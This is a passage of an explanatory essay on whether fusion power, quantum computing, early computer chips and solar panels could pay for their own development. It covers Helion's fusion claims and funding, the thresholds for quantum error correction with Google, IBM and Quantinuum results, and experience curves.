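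Producing some electricity from fusion is very different from producing more electricity than the machine uses. According to Helion's *Contact us* page, the company will look for proof that some of the energy returning to its capacitors came from fusion. Suppose a pulse uses 100 units of electricity and returns 90, of which 2 came from fusion. Polaris would then have demonstrated electricity from fusion while losing 10 units, and an electricity company would still have no use for it. The demonstration would nevertheless be an achievement. The plasma physicist Daniel Jassby told Becker in 2025 that nobody had yet produced any electric power from fusion, net or otherwise.

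Helion has also become less definite about when Orion, the plant it is building to supply Microsoft, will produce power. As recently as December 2025, Helion said on its website that Orion would produce at least 50 megawatts after an initial period. During 2026 it removed a prediction that the plant would begin producing electricity by 2028, and it now says only that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year. Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director, told a conference there was "no universe" in which the plant would reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Orion will not reach full power before 2029 or 2030. According to Siebens, the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but Neuhauser could not establish whether that includes supplying any electricity.

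Writing for the company in *How we conducted and measured D-T fusion*, Hua (2026) reports that Polaris produced measurable deuterium-tritium fusion and reached 150 million degrees. Łysoń (2026), in *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*, reports that state regulators granted Orion licences in June for radioactive materials and airborne radioactive emissions. The licences let construction move forward, but they are not evidence that the reactor will produce net power.

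Two physicists published papers in 2026 that question whether it can. In *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion* (2026), Timothée Nicolas calculates that a reactor of this type would have to confine its plasma for more than 10 milliseconds if its peak magnetic field were below 25 tesla. Nicolas also finds that most of the magnetic energy goes into the empty space around the plasma instead of heating it, yet the machine loses a little of all the energy it circulates. If it circulates 100 units to put 10 into the plasma and loses 5 percent, fusion would have to release 5 units, half as much energy as the plasma received, just to replace the loss. Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", but admitted to being pessimistic about every fusion company's chances of making electricity.

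Helion assumes that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Karl Lackner argues that this probably won't hold in a power plant. The assumption makes a large difference for Helion's fuel, deuterium and helium-3, because hot electrons radiate energy away. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that if nuclei and electrons are equally hot, this fuel needs nearly 50 times the triple product of deuterium and tritium to reach a Q of 1. Helion's analysis, *Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas*, treats the two temperatures separately. It finds that above about 230 million degrees the company's fuel and type of plasma do better than deuterium and tritium in a more conventional plasma.

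Helion has replied on its website that it can recover electricity much more efficiently than past estimates suggest, and that it can produce fusion and recover the energy before the nuclei cool. Both claims could be true in principle, since a fast enough pulse leaves little time for heat to pass to the electrons. But Nicolas asks for a long confinement time, while a short one would better answer Lackner's objection, so Helion has to show that a single pulse can satisfy both. Measurements of the recovered energy and of the temperatures of the nuclei and electrons would largely settle the matter. Helion generally publishes much less about its research than its competitors do, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

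Investors are still funding Helion despite the doubts. The company raised $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, and *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that it received more money in September, a week after Neuhauser's article.

### Investment and sales

Fusion companies have raised $14.2 billion in total, including a record $4.5 billion in the latest year, according to a Fusion Industry Association survey of 56 companies (Marshall 2026, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*). The industry supports more than 16,000 jobs. Commonwealth alone announced another $1 billion in July (Proctor 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*).

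None of the companies has sold electricity from fusion. Any revenue they have comes from other products and is small compared with the investment. SHINE expected $50 million from neutron sales in 2025, roughly 1 percent of what the industry raised in its record year.

The association's chief executive, Andrew Holland, points to agreements to buy fusion power as a sign that commercial fusion is on the horizon. Such contracts help companies raise money and find sites. But there was never much doubt that customers would buy fusion electricity at a competitive price, and it is still unclear whether anyone can supply it.

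Of the products that fusion companies sell while developing a reactor, superconducting magnets are the most closely related to the reactor itself. A tokamak needs them, so practice in making them directly improves the machine. Commonwealth has supplied magnets to a fusion experiment at the University of Wisconsin. But other fusion projects also depend on grants and investment, so selling to them mostly moves outside funding around within the field. Commonwealth's magnet work brought in more money from investors than from sales. Shankland writes that the company raised $1.8 billion after a successful 2021 test of a large prototype.

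Selling neutrons and medical isotopes brings in money from outside fusion, but the customers do not pay for higher gain. If a hospital needs more isotopes, the supplier can meet that need equally well by building a second low-gain machine. If Parisi and colleagues are right that one low-gain machine could meet world demand for molybdenum-99, an isotope business could reach the limit of its market without getting much closer to a power plant.

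Cancer therapy has even less in common with a fusion reactor. TAE Technologies, a Californian fusion company, set up a separate business that uses its particle-beam technology to make neutrons for treating tumours. Better beams could help TAE heat its plasma, but they would not show that the plasma can hold its heat. Any profits from the treatment will help fusion only if the owners choose to spend them on it. Early sales do more to advance a technology when customers want the same improvement that the final product needs, as with faster chips.

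For now, fusion companies depend on persuading investors that they are close to finishing development. TechSpot notes that they find it difficult to raise money without a clear route to revenue, which gives them a reason to promise early dates. Promising an early date helped Helion raise $1.5 billion, according to Neuhauser. A company that had quoted Cowley's mid-century date might have struggled to raise anything, so investors are more likely to hear from optimists.

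### Did the dates slip because the money did?

Many fusion researchers say instead that the dates were missed because governments never paid for the programme behind them. Their best evidence is a 1976 plan from the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran American fusion research. The plan set out five possible budgets for magnetic fusion. The agency expected a demonstration power plant in about 1990 with the largest budget and in about 2005 with the second smallest. The smallest budget kept spending roughly level, and the planners thought it might never produce a practical plant.

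The government spent less than any of these. The yearly budget for magnetic fusion peaked in the mid-1980s at a little under $500 million and had fallen to about $230 million by 1997. After inflation, that was far below even the level budget. Citing the 1990 date as a failed prediction is unfair, because the planners made it conditional on funding they never received. Their forecast for the budget they actually got has been right so far.

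But the plan can't show that the larger budgets would have worked, because nobody tried them. A forecast that low spending will produce no plant would also come true if fusion were simply too hard. The planners had a reason to be optimistic about what more money would achieve, since they ran the programme and were asking Congress to increase its budget.

Later projects offer a partial test, because some were late or slow without a comparable collapse in funding. The National Ignition Facility opened in 2009 and took 13 years to reach a gain above 1, although it was a weapons laboratory that did not depend on investors interested in electricity. ITER's recent delays came from faulty equipment. Helion missed its 2024 target and then softened its 2028 target during a period of record investment in fusion. These cases look more like Merrow and colleagues' pioneer plants, which ran into trouble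 because the technology was new, than like projects that ran out of money.

Funding probably still affects how quickly fusion develops. Tammy Ma, one of the National Ignition Facility's lead scientists, told Becker that a worldwide effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could bring fusion to the grid sooner. Ma also rejects the common claim that only engineering problems remain, because the facility's shots do not ignite every time. The cuts of the 1980s and 1990s very likely delayed magnetic fusion by years, as they would delay any project with no sales revenue, but an engineer with a full budget in 1976 would still have had to learn how to build a blanket, breed tritium and protect the reactor wall from neutrons. No one has yet done any of these at the scale of a power plant.

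## Why does a quantum computer need error correction before it is useful?

The best quantum computers make a mistake about once every thousand operations, while most calculations that customers might pay for need millions or billions of operations. A machine that cannot correct its errors as it goes will almost certainly get such a calculation wrong. Physicists know how to correct the errors, but the method needs many extra qubits and works only if the qubits are already fairly reliable.

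Developers of quantum computers face a physical threshold, beyond which error correction removes more errors than it introduces, and a commercial one, beyond which the machine is worth buying. Google passed the physical threshold in 2024, but there is little sign that anyone has passed the commercial one.

### Qubits and noise

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be 0, 1 or a combination of both. A group of qubits can hold a combination of all the patterns of 0s and 1s that the same number of bits could form. A quantum algorithm makes these patterns interfere, so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. Reading the qubits gives only one pattern, so a quantum computer is faster only on problems for which someone has found a suitable algorithm. These problems include simulating molecules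 and breaking some widely used codes.

Errors are a much bigger problem for qubits than for bits, as the US National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) explains. If the signal for a bit is slightly off, the circuit can push it back to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. But a qubit can hold any combination of 0 and 1, so a slightly wrong combination looks just as valid as the right one, and small errors build up.

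Suppose each operation has a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong. A run of 1,000 operations then has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. With 10,000 operations, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

The physicist John Preskill coined the term NISQ, short for noisy intermediate-scale quantum, for machines with this limitation. In *Simulating quantum field theory with a quantum computer* (2018), he described them as having from 50 to a few hundred qubits, and expected noise to drown out the answer after about 1,000 two-qubit operations. Physicists could use these machines to study matter in new ways, because ordinary computers could not simulate the machines by brute force. Preskill hoped they would have practical uses too, but was not sure.

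### How error correction works

The simplest way to protect an ordinary bit is to keep three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of flipping, the vote is wrong only when at least two flip, which happens 2.8 percent of the time. But if each copy has a 60 percent chance of flipping, the vote is wrong 65 percent of the time, so a single copy would be more reliable.

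Nobody can copy an unknown qubit, and reading it destroys the combination of 0 and 1 it holds. Quantum error correction avoids both problems by spreading the information in one qubit over many physical qubits. Additional qubits repeatedly check whether groups of neighbours are still consistent, without revealing the information. A program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, uses the results to work out which errors probably occurred. The whole group of physical qubits acts as one protected qubit, called a logical qubit, and each round of checks is called a cycle.

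The qubits that check for errors also make them, so a larger group of qubits has more errors to correct as well as more capacity to correct them. According to the threshold theorem, which dates from the late 1990s, engineers can make the logical error rate as low as they like by adding qubits if the physical error rate is below a critical value. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020) puts this threshold at about 1 percent for the surface code, the most widely studied method.

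The surface code arranges its qubits in a square grid. A good approximation for its logical error rate is

p_L = A × (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold, A is a constant and p_L is the chance that a logical qubit suffers an error in one cycle. The code distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without any check noticing. A code can correct any number of errors up to (d − 1)/2, so it takes (d + 1)/2 of them at once to defeat it. That is why this number is the exponent.

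*Space and Time Cost of Continuous Rotations in Surface Codes* (2025) uses A = 0.1, a threshold of 1 percent, and about 2d² physical qubits per logical qubit. The table applies these figures to physical error rates below and above the threshold.

| Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical error rate if p = 0.1% | If p = 0.5% | If p = 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 8.3 |
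| 5 | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 7.5 |
| 7 | 98 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 6.8 |
| 11 | 242 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 640 | 1 in 5.6 |
| 17 | 578 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 4.2 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 2.9 |

With a physical error rate of 0.1 percent, the ratio p/p_th is 0.1. At distance 3 the logical error rate is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001, so a logical qubit made of 18 physical qubits is no more reliable than one physical qubit. At distance 25 the rate is 0.1 × 0.1¹³, or 10⁻¹⁴, and each logical qubit takes about 1,250 physical ones. A calculation that used 1,000 of these logical qubits for a billion cycles would fail about 1 percent of the time, but it would need a machine with 1.25 million physical qubits.

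Error correction requires far fewer physical qubits when the physical error rate is well below the threshold. At a physical error rate of 0.5 percent, error correction would still work, but reaching a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ would take about 15,000 physical qubits per logical qubit.

When the physical error rate is above the threshold, adding qubits increases logical errors. At a physical error rate of 1.1 percent, going from 18 physical qubits to 1,250 raises the logical error rate from 12 percent per cycle to 35 percent. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (2026) explains that larger codes deteriorate faster because errors have more opportunities to spread. A company in this position has to make better qubits first, because spending more on the same hardware won't solve its problem.

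The rule is an approximation, and the table's figures for larger distances extrapolate well beyond what anyone has tested on a surface code. *Closed form logical error rate approximations for surface codes* (Regev, Dilley and Bennink, 2026) calculates logical error rates by counting the combinations of errors that defeat the code. Its results match the usual rule in the cases previously studied but differ from it in some new ones, where the benefit of a larger code shrinks quickly beyond a certain size.

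### Google passes the physical threshold

Google's Willow chip was the first to clearly demonstrate a surface code below the threshold. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) compared codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on the 105-qubit chip. Each step up in distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest code had an error rate of 0.143 percent per cycle and preserved its information 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit did. When the researchers deliberately added noise, the error rates of the three codes converged and then crossed, as the theory predicts.

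Willow was only just good enough. Its factor of 2.14 means its physical error rate was roughly half the threshold, close to the middle case in the table. If every further step brought the same improvement, a logical qubit that failed once in a million cycles would take about 1,460 physical qubits, and one that failed once in 10 billion would take about 5,200.

The experiment also stored information but did not calculate with it. Google's researchers found bursts of errors that struck about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, roughly every hour, for reasons they did not understand. Error-correcting codes handle scattered errors much better than clustered ones. In tests with a simpler code, these bursts kept the error rate from falling below about 1 in 10 billion, however many qubits the researchers used.

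### How good is good enough for a buyer?

To pass the commercial threshold, a quantum computer must do something a buyer wants, and do it better or more cheaply than an ordinary computer can. Researchers disagree about how reliable it must be to do that.

Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) are the most optimistic, arguing in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* that a logical error rate between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million would already make some commercially valuable calculations possible. They work for Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers and hopes to reach that range soon. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) puts the minimum for useful work at 100 logical qubits and a lower error rate of about 1 in 10 billion. Large chemistry calculations and codebreaking would need more than 1,000 logical qubits and an error rate of 1 in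 a quadrillion or lower.

*Beyond NISQ* (Preskill, 2025) describes a machine that could perform about a million operations, perhaps with 100 logical qubits. Preskill expects scientists to learn from it but says he can't promise it would have commercial uses.

These error rates differ by a factor of up to a billion, but the machines would differ much less. If physical qubits fail 0.1 percent of the time, the scaling rule implies that each logical qubit needs about 160 physical qubits to reach an error rate of 1 in a million and about 1,460 to reach 10⁻¹⁵. Once hardware is well below the threshold, each additional qubit greatly reduces the error rate. A quantum computer might therefore go from commercially worthless to valuable fairly quickly, although it would still need tens of thousands to millions of physical qubits.

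It is harder to explain why a weaker quantum computer could not earn money in the meantime, but the main reason is competition from ordinary computers. If a calculation is short enough for a noisy quantum computer to finish, an ordinary computer can usually do it for almost nothing, and the exceptions so far have mainly interested scientists. Ordinary computers also keep improving. Preskill notes that classical methods are advancing impressively at simulating quantum systems, which is one of the most promising applications of quantum computers.

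### The National Academies' warning

In 2019 the National Academies committee said that the number of qubits could keep growing exponentially, as many people expected, only if investment did too. The number of components on a computer chip had grown that way through what the committee called a "virtuous cycle", in which exponentially growing revenue attracted new people and industries. To sustain such investment, quantum computing would probably need a similar cycle, with small quantum computers selling well enough to pay for bigger ones.

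Such a cycle was difficult to start because error correction needed far more qubits than engineers could build in the next few years. The machines for sale in that period would be noisy, and noisy machines had no practical applications. The committee concluded that it would be essential to develop commercial applications for these machines by the early 2020s, and it called research on the problem a matter of "immediate urgency".

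If the machines did not sell, government money might be essential to prevent a significant decline in research, and progress would depend on governments continuing to increase their funding. Even then, the committee thought that researchers would probably have to reach intermediate milestones.

The committee refused to predict when a large error-corrected machine would arrive. To break even a fairly short encryption key, engineers would need a machine more than 100,000 times as large as those that existed then, with error rates about 100 times lower. The committee saw no guarantee that engineers would manage to build one.

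### What happened instead

In *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021), Preskill wrote that noisy quantum computers would not change the world by themselves, at least not right away, but were a step towards more powerful machines. By 2025 he went further, saying that nobody had demonstrated a commercially valuable use in which a noisy machine beat the best ordinary hardware and software, and that there was no persuasive theoretical reason to expect one.

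IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave, quantum computing companies listed on American stock exchanges, reported combined sales of about $63 million for 2024 and losses several times as large. Public bodies were among their most important customers. That year, for example, IonQ won a $54.5 million contract from the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

Laboratories and companies that pay to experiment with quantum computers are a niche market. In one respect they are better customers than the hospitals that buy isotopes from fusion companies, because they want more qubits and fewer errors, the same improvements that a useful machine needs. But they are paying to learn about quantum computing, and their research budgets do not grow just because the machines improve, so their spending resembles the capped revenue in the growth model.

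Governments supplied some of the missing money. The US National Quantum Initiative Act, passed in December 2018, authorised more than $1.2 billion over five years. In 2024 the governments of Australia and Queensland committed 940 million Australian dollars to PsiQuantum, a company that had not yet built a useful machine. The State of Illinois created a national centre for quantum algorithms, and IBM installed a quantum computer to support it (Letzter, 2026, *Chicago’s bid to lead the country in quantum computing*).

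Private money came mainly from Google and IBM, which could pay for quantum research with profits from their other businesses, and from investors in specialist companies such as Quantinuum, which raised $600 million in 2025. The committee had acknowledged that private companies played a large role, but it focused its warning on sales and government funding and gave little weight to the possibility that investors would wait so long for a product.

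The hardware improved quickly despite the lack of sales. The committee reported that in mid-2018, two-qubit operations failed more than a few percent of the time on machines with five or more qubits. On Quantinuum's latest machine, the figure is about 0.1 percent. The decline the committee feared did not happen, at least partly because the external funding it considered necessary continued. The committee was right that noisy machines would struggle to start a commercial feedback loop, but a field without one can still progress rapidly as long as its funders are patient.

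As the committee expected, milestones have replaced sales as evidence of progress. But for two prominent announcements in 2026, the press releases made stronger claims than the research papers.

### IBM's 70 logical qubits

In July, IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had carried out 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits. The run took about 15 minutes, and IBM said leading classical methods would take infeasibly long. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era."

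The computer's task was to run a random sequence of operations and produce patterns of 0s and 1s with the right frequencies. The researchers built most of the sequence from Clifford operations, which an ordinary computer can simulate easily, and added 468 operations called T gates to make the sequence hard to simulate. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) point out in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* that this kind of task is a benchmark and not an application for customers.

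In August, Manabe and colleagues also showed that an ordinary computer could do the calculation. The qubits formed an open line, so the team could work along it from one end to the other instead of following the calculation forwards in time. Using 256 Nvidia chips, they calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37.3 minutes. They estimated that producing samples of similar quality would take 10.6 minutes, compared with 16.1 on the quantum computer. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, the 37-minute calculation would cost less than $500.

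The calculation indicated that the outputs of IBM's machine were about as accurate as the company had said, but it also removed the machine's advantage over ordinary computers.

Martiel, Chung and colleagues therefore report a different experiment in the current version of the IBM and Chicago paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026). It uses 64 logical qubits arranged in a closed ring. Manabe and colleagues, now co-authors of the paper, think their exact methods can't practically simulate the new experiment. Martiel and colleagues expect the simulation time to change again as methods and hardware improve.

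The new experiment used only 76 physical qubits, far fewer than the tens of thousands that 64 logical qubits would require in the worked example. It needed so few because it detected errors without correcting them. The researchers discarded any run that failed a check and kept only about 1 in 2,600. *Scalable logical qubits* uses the term in its title only for qubits that a machine corrects repeatedly throughout a calculation, so IBM's qubits would not qualify.

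Discarding runs becomes impractical as calculations get longer. If doubling the length of a calculation squares the chance of a clean run, the researchers would keep only about 1 run in 6.8 million for a calculation twice as long. Collecting the same number of samples would take 26 days instead of 14.5 minutes. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely.

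Their method is useful beyond the benchmark. It cut the effective error rate of the operations about tenfold, and it let the researchers put a lower limit on the accuracy of a result they could not check directly. Future customers will want a similar guarantee for answers that no ordinary computer can verify. But no buyer needed these answers, and a change in software alone eliminated the original lead within weeks.

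### Quantinuum's five errors in a million

In October, Quantinuum (2026) announced a record of "just five errors in a million operations" on Helios, a computer whose 98 qubits are electrically charged atoms. The company's research paper, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues' *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), gives this as the error rate per correction cycle for a single logical qubit in storage. The researchers built the logical qubit from 73 physical qubits, ran 29,000 trials of 20 cycles each, and lost the information in three trials. With so few failures, the estimate is very uncertain, and their range for the true rate is about 3 to 9 per million.

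Operations on pairs of logical qubits had an error rate of about 70 per million. The researchers used smaller codes, of distance 5, for these tests because Helios does not have enough qubits for two logical qubits of distance 7. The error rate was still about 14 times lower than for the same operations without error correction.

The rate of improvement may matter more than the record. Each step up in code distance cut the storage error rate by a factor of about 12, compared with 2.14 for Willow. If that continued, a logical qubit that failed once in 10 billion cycles would take about 430 physical qubits, rather than the 5,200 needed on hardware like Willow's. A hundred such logical qubits would take 43,000 physical qubits, about 440 times as many as Helios has.

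More efficient codes could reduce that number. In September, Berthusen and colleagues stored two logical qubits in 20 physical ones on the same machine, not counting the qubits used to check for errors. The error rate was higher, at about 46 errors per million cycles for each logical qubit. Their simulations suggest that moderately better hardware would bring the rate into the range they consider commercially valuable.

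Neither team has run a complete error-corrected calculation. They tested only logical Clifford operations, and a useful quantum computer also needs T gates. Lavasani and colleagues still have to show that they can prepare the states that T gates require, with error rates that fall as the code grows. They also decoded the results after the experiment, whereas a working machine would have to decode them during the calculation.

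Speed could be a problem for buyers too. Lavasani and colleagues' timings imply that a cycle on Helios takes a few milliseconds, while one on Google's hardware takes about a microsecond. At 3 milliseconds each, a billion cycles would take about 35 days, compared with 18 minutes on Google's machine. Customers might accept the wait for a calculation no other computer could do, but it would limit how many calculations the operator could sell on each machine.

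### The promised dates

Quantinuum expects to achieve fault tolerance by 2029. In June 2025 IBM announced that it would deliver a fault-tolerant computer, Starling, in 2029. In 2021 Google set a goal of building a useful error-corrected machine by 2029. Outsiders will soon be able to check whether the companies have met these targets, and the results of 2024 and 2026 make the targets more credible than they would have been when error correction still added more errors than it removed.

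Fault tolerance alone would not make the machines worth buying. DARPA's programme is testing whether any design can produce more value than it costs by 2033, four years after the companies' target. IBM plans for Starling to run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, which implies an error rate of roughly 1 in 100 million. That rate is within the range that Berthusen and colleagues consider commercially valuable, but about 100 times too high for even the least demanding work described in *Scalable logical qubits*. Even if IBM delivers Starling on time, its main customers could be research laboratories.

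## How did computer chips and solar panels pay their way while they improved?

Early computer chips and solar panels sold because a few customers, mostly government agencies, needed something very small or light and would pay almost any price for it. As prices fell, makers sold to larger groups of customers who would pay less. Sales then covered much of the cost of further improvement, but neither technology paid for itself at every stage. A telephone company and several governments funded much of the early research, and solar panels needed years of subsidy before they could compete with ordinary power stations.

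### Chips: from missiles to phones

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors wired together. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, demonstrated the first transistor in 1947, so telephone customers had paid for the invention before there were any transistors to sell.

Early transistors went into hearing aids and portable radios, but the armed forces paid far more for them. Missiles needed parts that worked over a wide range of temperatures, which silicon transistors did better than cheaper germanium ones. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, report that military buyers paid about four times the civilian price in the late 1950s. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, cites an estimate closer to double.

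In 1957 American companies sold 1 million silicon transistors at an average of $17.81 each. In 1965 they sold 274.5 million at 86 cents. The price had fallen by 95 percent, but yearly revenue had risen from about $18 million to $236 million.

Chips followed a similar path. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the first ones were slow and cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced, and IBM decided not to use them in its main new range of computers. But in a rocket, the weight they saved was worth the price. One demonstration computer used 587 chips in place of 8,500 transistors and other parts.

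*Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) gives the prices that the designers of the Apollo guidance computer paid for chips. Their laboratory had earlier ordered 64 handmade chips for a missile project, at $1,000 each. In 1962 it bought 100 from the chipmaker Fairchild at $43.50 each, mainly to find out whether the product was real. The first version of the Apollo computer used nearly 200,000 chips, at an average of $20 to $30 each. In 1963 the Apollo project used 60 percent of the chips made in the United States.

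Within a few years Apollo was a minor customer. The computer maker Burroughs alone planned to buy 20 million chips, while the second version of the Apollo computer needed about 800,000. The leading chip makers lost interest in Apollo, which was a demanding client, and Philco, Ford's electronics subsidiary, supplied most of its chips instead.

The table uses Langlois and Steinmueller's figures for American chip sales.

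| Year | Total sales | Government | Computer makers | All other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | 38% | 52% |

Slomovic gives a higher government share for 1965, 72 percent, but shows the same steep decline. The share fell even though government purchases grew from $4 million to about $208 million over these years, because everyone else's purchases grew much faster.

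Many of the new buyers made calculators. In the mid-1960s a calculator was as big as a typewriter and cost over $1,000, according to *A Craving for Calculation* (2024). Texas Instruments built a pocket-sized prototype in 1966 but could not yet mass-produce the chips for it. By 1970 calculators used half the chips made by the industry's fastest-growing manufacturing process. Small models cost $200 or less in 1971 and as little as $17 a few years later, and makers sold seven million pocket calculators in 1973. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan estimates that calculators used about 40 percent of the complex chips made in Japan in the early 1970s.

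Calculators also led to the microprocessor, a single chip that can follow any program. In 1969 the Japanese calculator maker Busicom hired Intel to produce a set of about eight chips. Intel was a new company and took the job partly to earn money while it built up its main business, memory chips. Intel engineer Ted Hoff proposed four simpler chips instead, one of which was the first commercial microprocessor. Most calculator makers continued to use cheaper specialised chips, but makers of machine tools, cars and eventually personal computers bought microprocessors. Personal computer sales reached seven million a year in 1985, and smartphone shipments first exceeded a billion a year in 2013.

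### What chip sales paid for

In 1959 American semiconductor companies, which then mostly made transistors and similar parts, spent $54 million of their own money on research, or 13 percent of their sales of about $402 million. By 1977 the industry's sales had reached about $4.6 billion. The same 13 percent would have paid for about $600 million of research, roughly five times as much as in 1959 after inflation. The companies could afford more ambitious research every few years without spending a larger share of their sales on it.

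Slomovic reports that chip makers also typically spent 15 to 20 percent of their sales on buildings and equipment, and Intel spent 27 percent. The National Academies committee said quantum computing would probably need a similar cycle, in which sales pay for further improvement.

Even a profitable chip maker has to pay for its next factory before the factory earns anything. According to a white paper by the research centre ICLE, companies commit enormous sums to each new generation of chips years before they can be sure of the demand. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing finer circuits, arrived years late despite the industry's large sales.

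It is debatable whether the early military orders count as the industry paying its own way. They were real sales, since the armed forces received working parts that they wanted. But taxpayers provided the money, and the Cold War determined how much. The government also reduced the companies' risk by paying them while work was in progress. Langlois and Steinmueller call this revenue "indirect research finance" and think that without it American companies would have progressed more slowly, at a pace closer to that of their European and Japanese competitors.

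Direct research grants seem to have mattered less than orders. The government paid for about a quarter of American semiconductor research in the late 1950s, and each of the armed services had its own programme for shrinking electronics, but none of those programmes produced the chip. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed it with their own money, although they knew that the military badly wanted smaller circuits.

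Government support returned when Japanese competitors threatened the chip industry. According to Slomovic, the research partnership Sematech was receiving $100 million a year from the government and $150 million from its member companies in 1988. By then, the industry had been selling chips for more than 25 years.

### Solar panels: from satellites to the grid

Solar panels were even more expensive at first. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Bistline's review of Gregory Nemet's 2019 book of the same name, puts the cost of solar electricity at $300,000 per megawatt-hour when it was first used commercially in 1957. That is $300 per kilowatt-hour, compared with a generating cost of about 2 cents now. But satellite owners had few alternatives, because a satellite cannot connect to a power station.

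*Solar Photovoltaics* (Nemet 2012) describes a series of niche markets, each with buyers less willing to pay a high price than those in the last. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American space programme and Department of Defense bought more than half of the world's solar panels. Later markets included remote telephone relay stations, off-grid homes, toys, watches and calculators. A calculator uses so little power that the price per kilowatt-hour hardly matters to its owner.

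These customers kept the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, when energy was cheap and governments had lost interest in alternatives. Nemet considers niche markets most effective when they exist without government support, but warns that many technologies have no such markets.

Customers did not pay for most of the early technical progress in solar panels, however. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s the United States invested over $1 billion in solar research, and nearly all of the twenty most important improvements date from that decade. Nemet counts 16 advances in cell efficiency after 1980, 10 of which came from universities and government laboratories. Solar companies also used surplus purified silicon from chip makers and sliced it with wire saws from the tyre industry, so buyers of computers and tyres helped to make solar panels cheaper.

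Calculators and remote homes would never need enough solar panels to power a country. The next market, ordinary rooftops, was much larger but depended on subsidies. Japan began paying part of the cost of rooftop systems in 1994 and reduced the payment to zero over ten years. The think tank MacroPolo reports that the cost of installation fell by more than 65 percent in the following decade. In 2000 Germany guaranteed a generous price to anyone who supplied solar power to the grid, which persuaded manufacturers to build bigger factories and specialised machines. Chinese companies expanded production much further in the 2010s.

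As late as 2012, Nemet wrote that solar power was still too expensive for widespread use. It had therefore been below the competitive threshold for electricity companies for more than half a century, although other customers had been buying it throughout. Subsidies sustained it through most of the transition from those customers to the grid. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* reports that panel prices have fallen by another 75 percent since 2017. Renewable sources are about to overtake coal as the world's largest source of electricity, mainly because of solar.

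### The experience curve

Many forecasters describe this kind of progress with an experience curve, which plots the cost of a product against the total number of units that its makers have ever produced. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of aeroplanes followed a regular pattern on such a plot. Wright's law, as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) sets it out, is

c = c₀ × (z / z₀)^(−α),

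where c₀ is the cost today, z₀ is total production to date, and c is the cost once total production has reached z. The exponent α measures how quickly the cost falls. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles, and it equals 1 − 2^(−α).

A learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to an α of about 0.32. At that rate, a product that costs $100 today will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. After ten doublings, when makers have produced 1,024 times as many units in total as they have today, it will cost 0.8¹⁰ × $100, or about $11. With a learning rate of 10 percent it would still cost $35, and with 30 percent it would cost less than $3.

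The silicon transistor prices above imply a learning rate of nearly 30 percent between 1957 and 1965. Slomovic gives a similar figure for memory chips in the 1970s, whose price per bit fell by 32 percent with each doubling.

Each doubling of total production requires making as many units as all the earlier production. A company that has made 1,000 units must make another 1,000 for the first doubling, but 512,000 for the tenth. Costs will therefore fall more slowly over time unless the company keeps finding larger markets.

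The curve can also be used to estimate how much external funding a gap between markets requires. Suppose a product costs $100 after the first 1,000 units and has a learning rate of 20 percent. Ordinary buyers will pay only $32.77, which is what a unit will cost once cumulative production has doubled five times, to 32,000 units. Covering the losses until then would take about $383,000. If niche buyers pay the full cost of every unit up to 8,000, the losses that still need outside funding fall by more than half, to about $156,000.

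### Does making more of a product cause its cost to fall?

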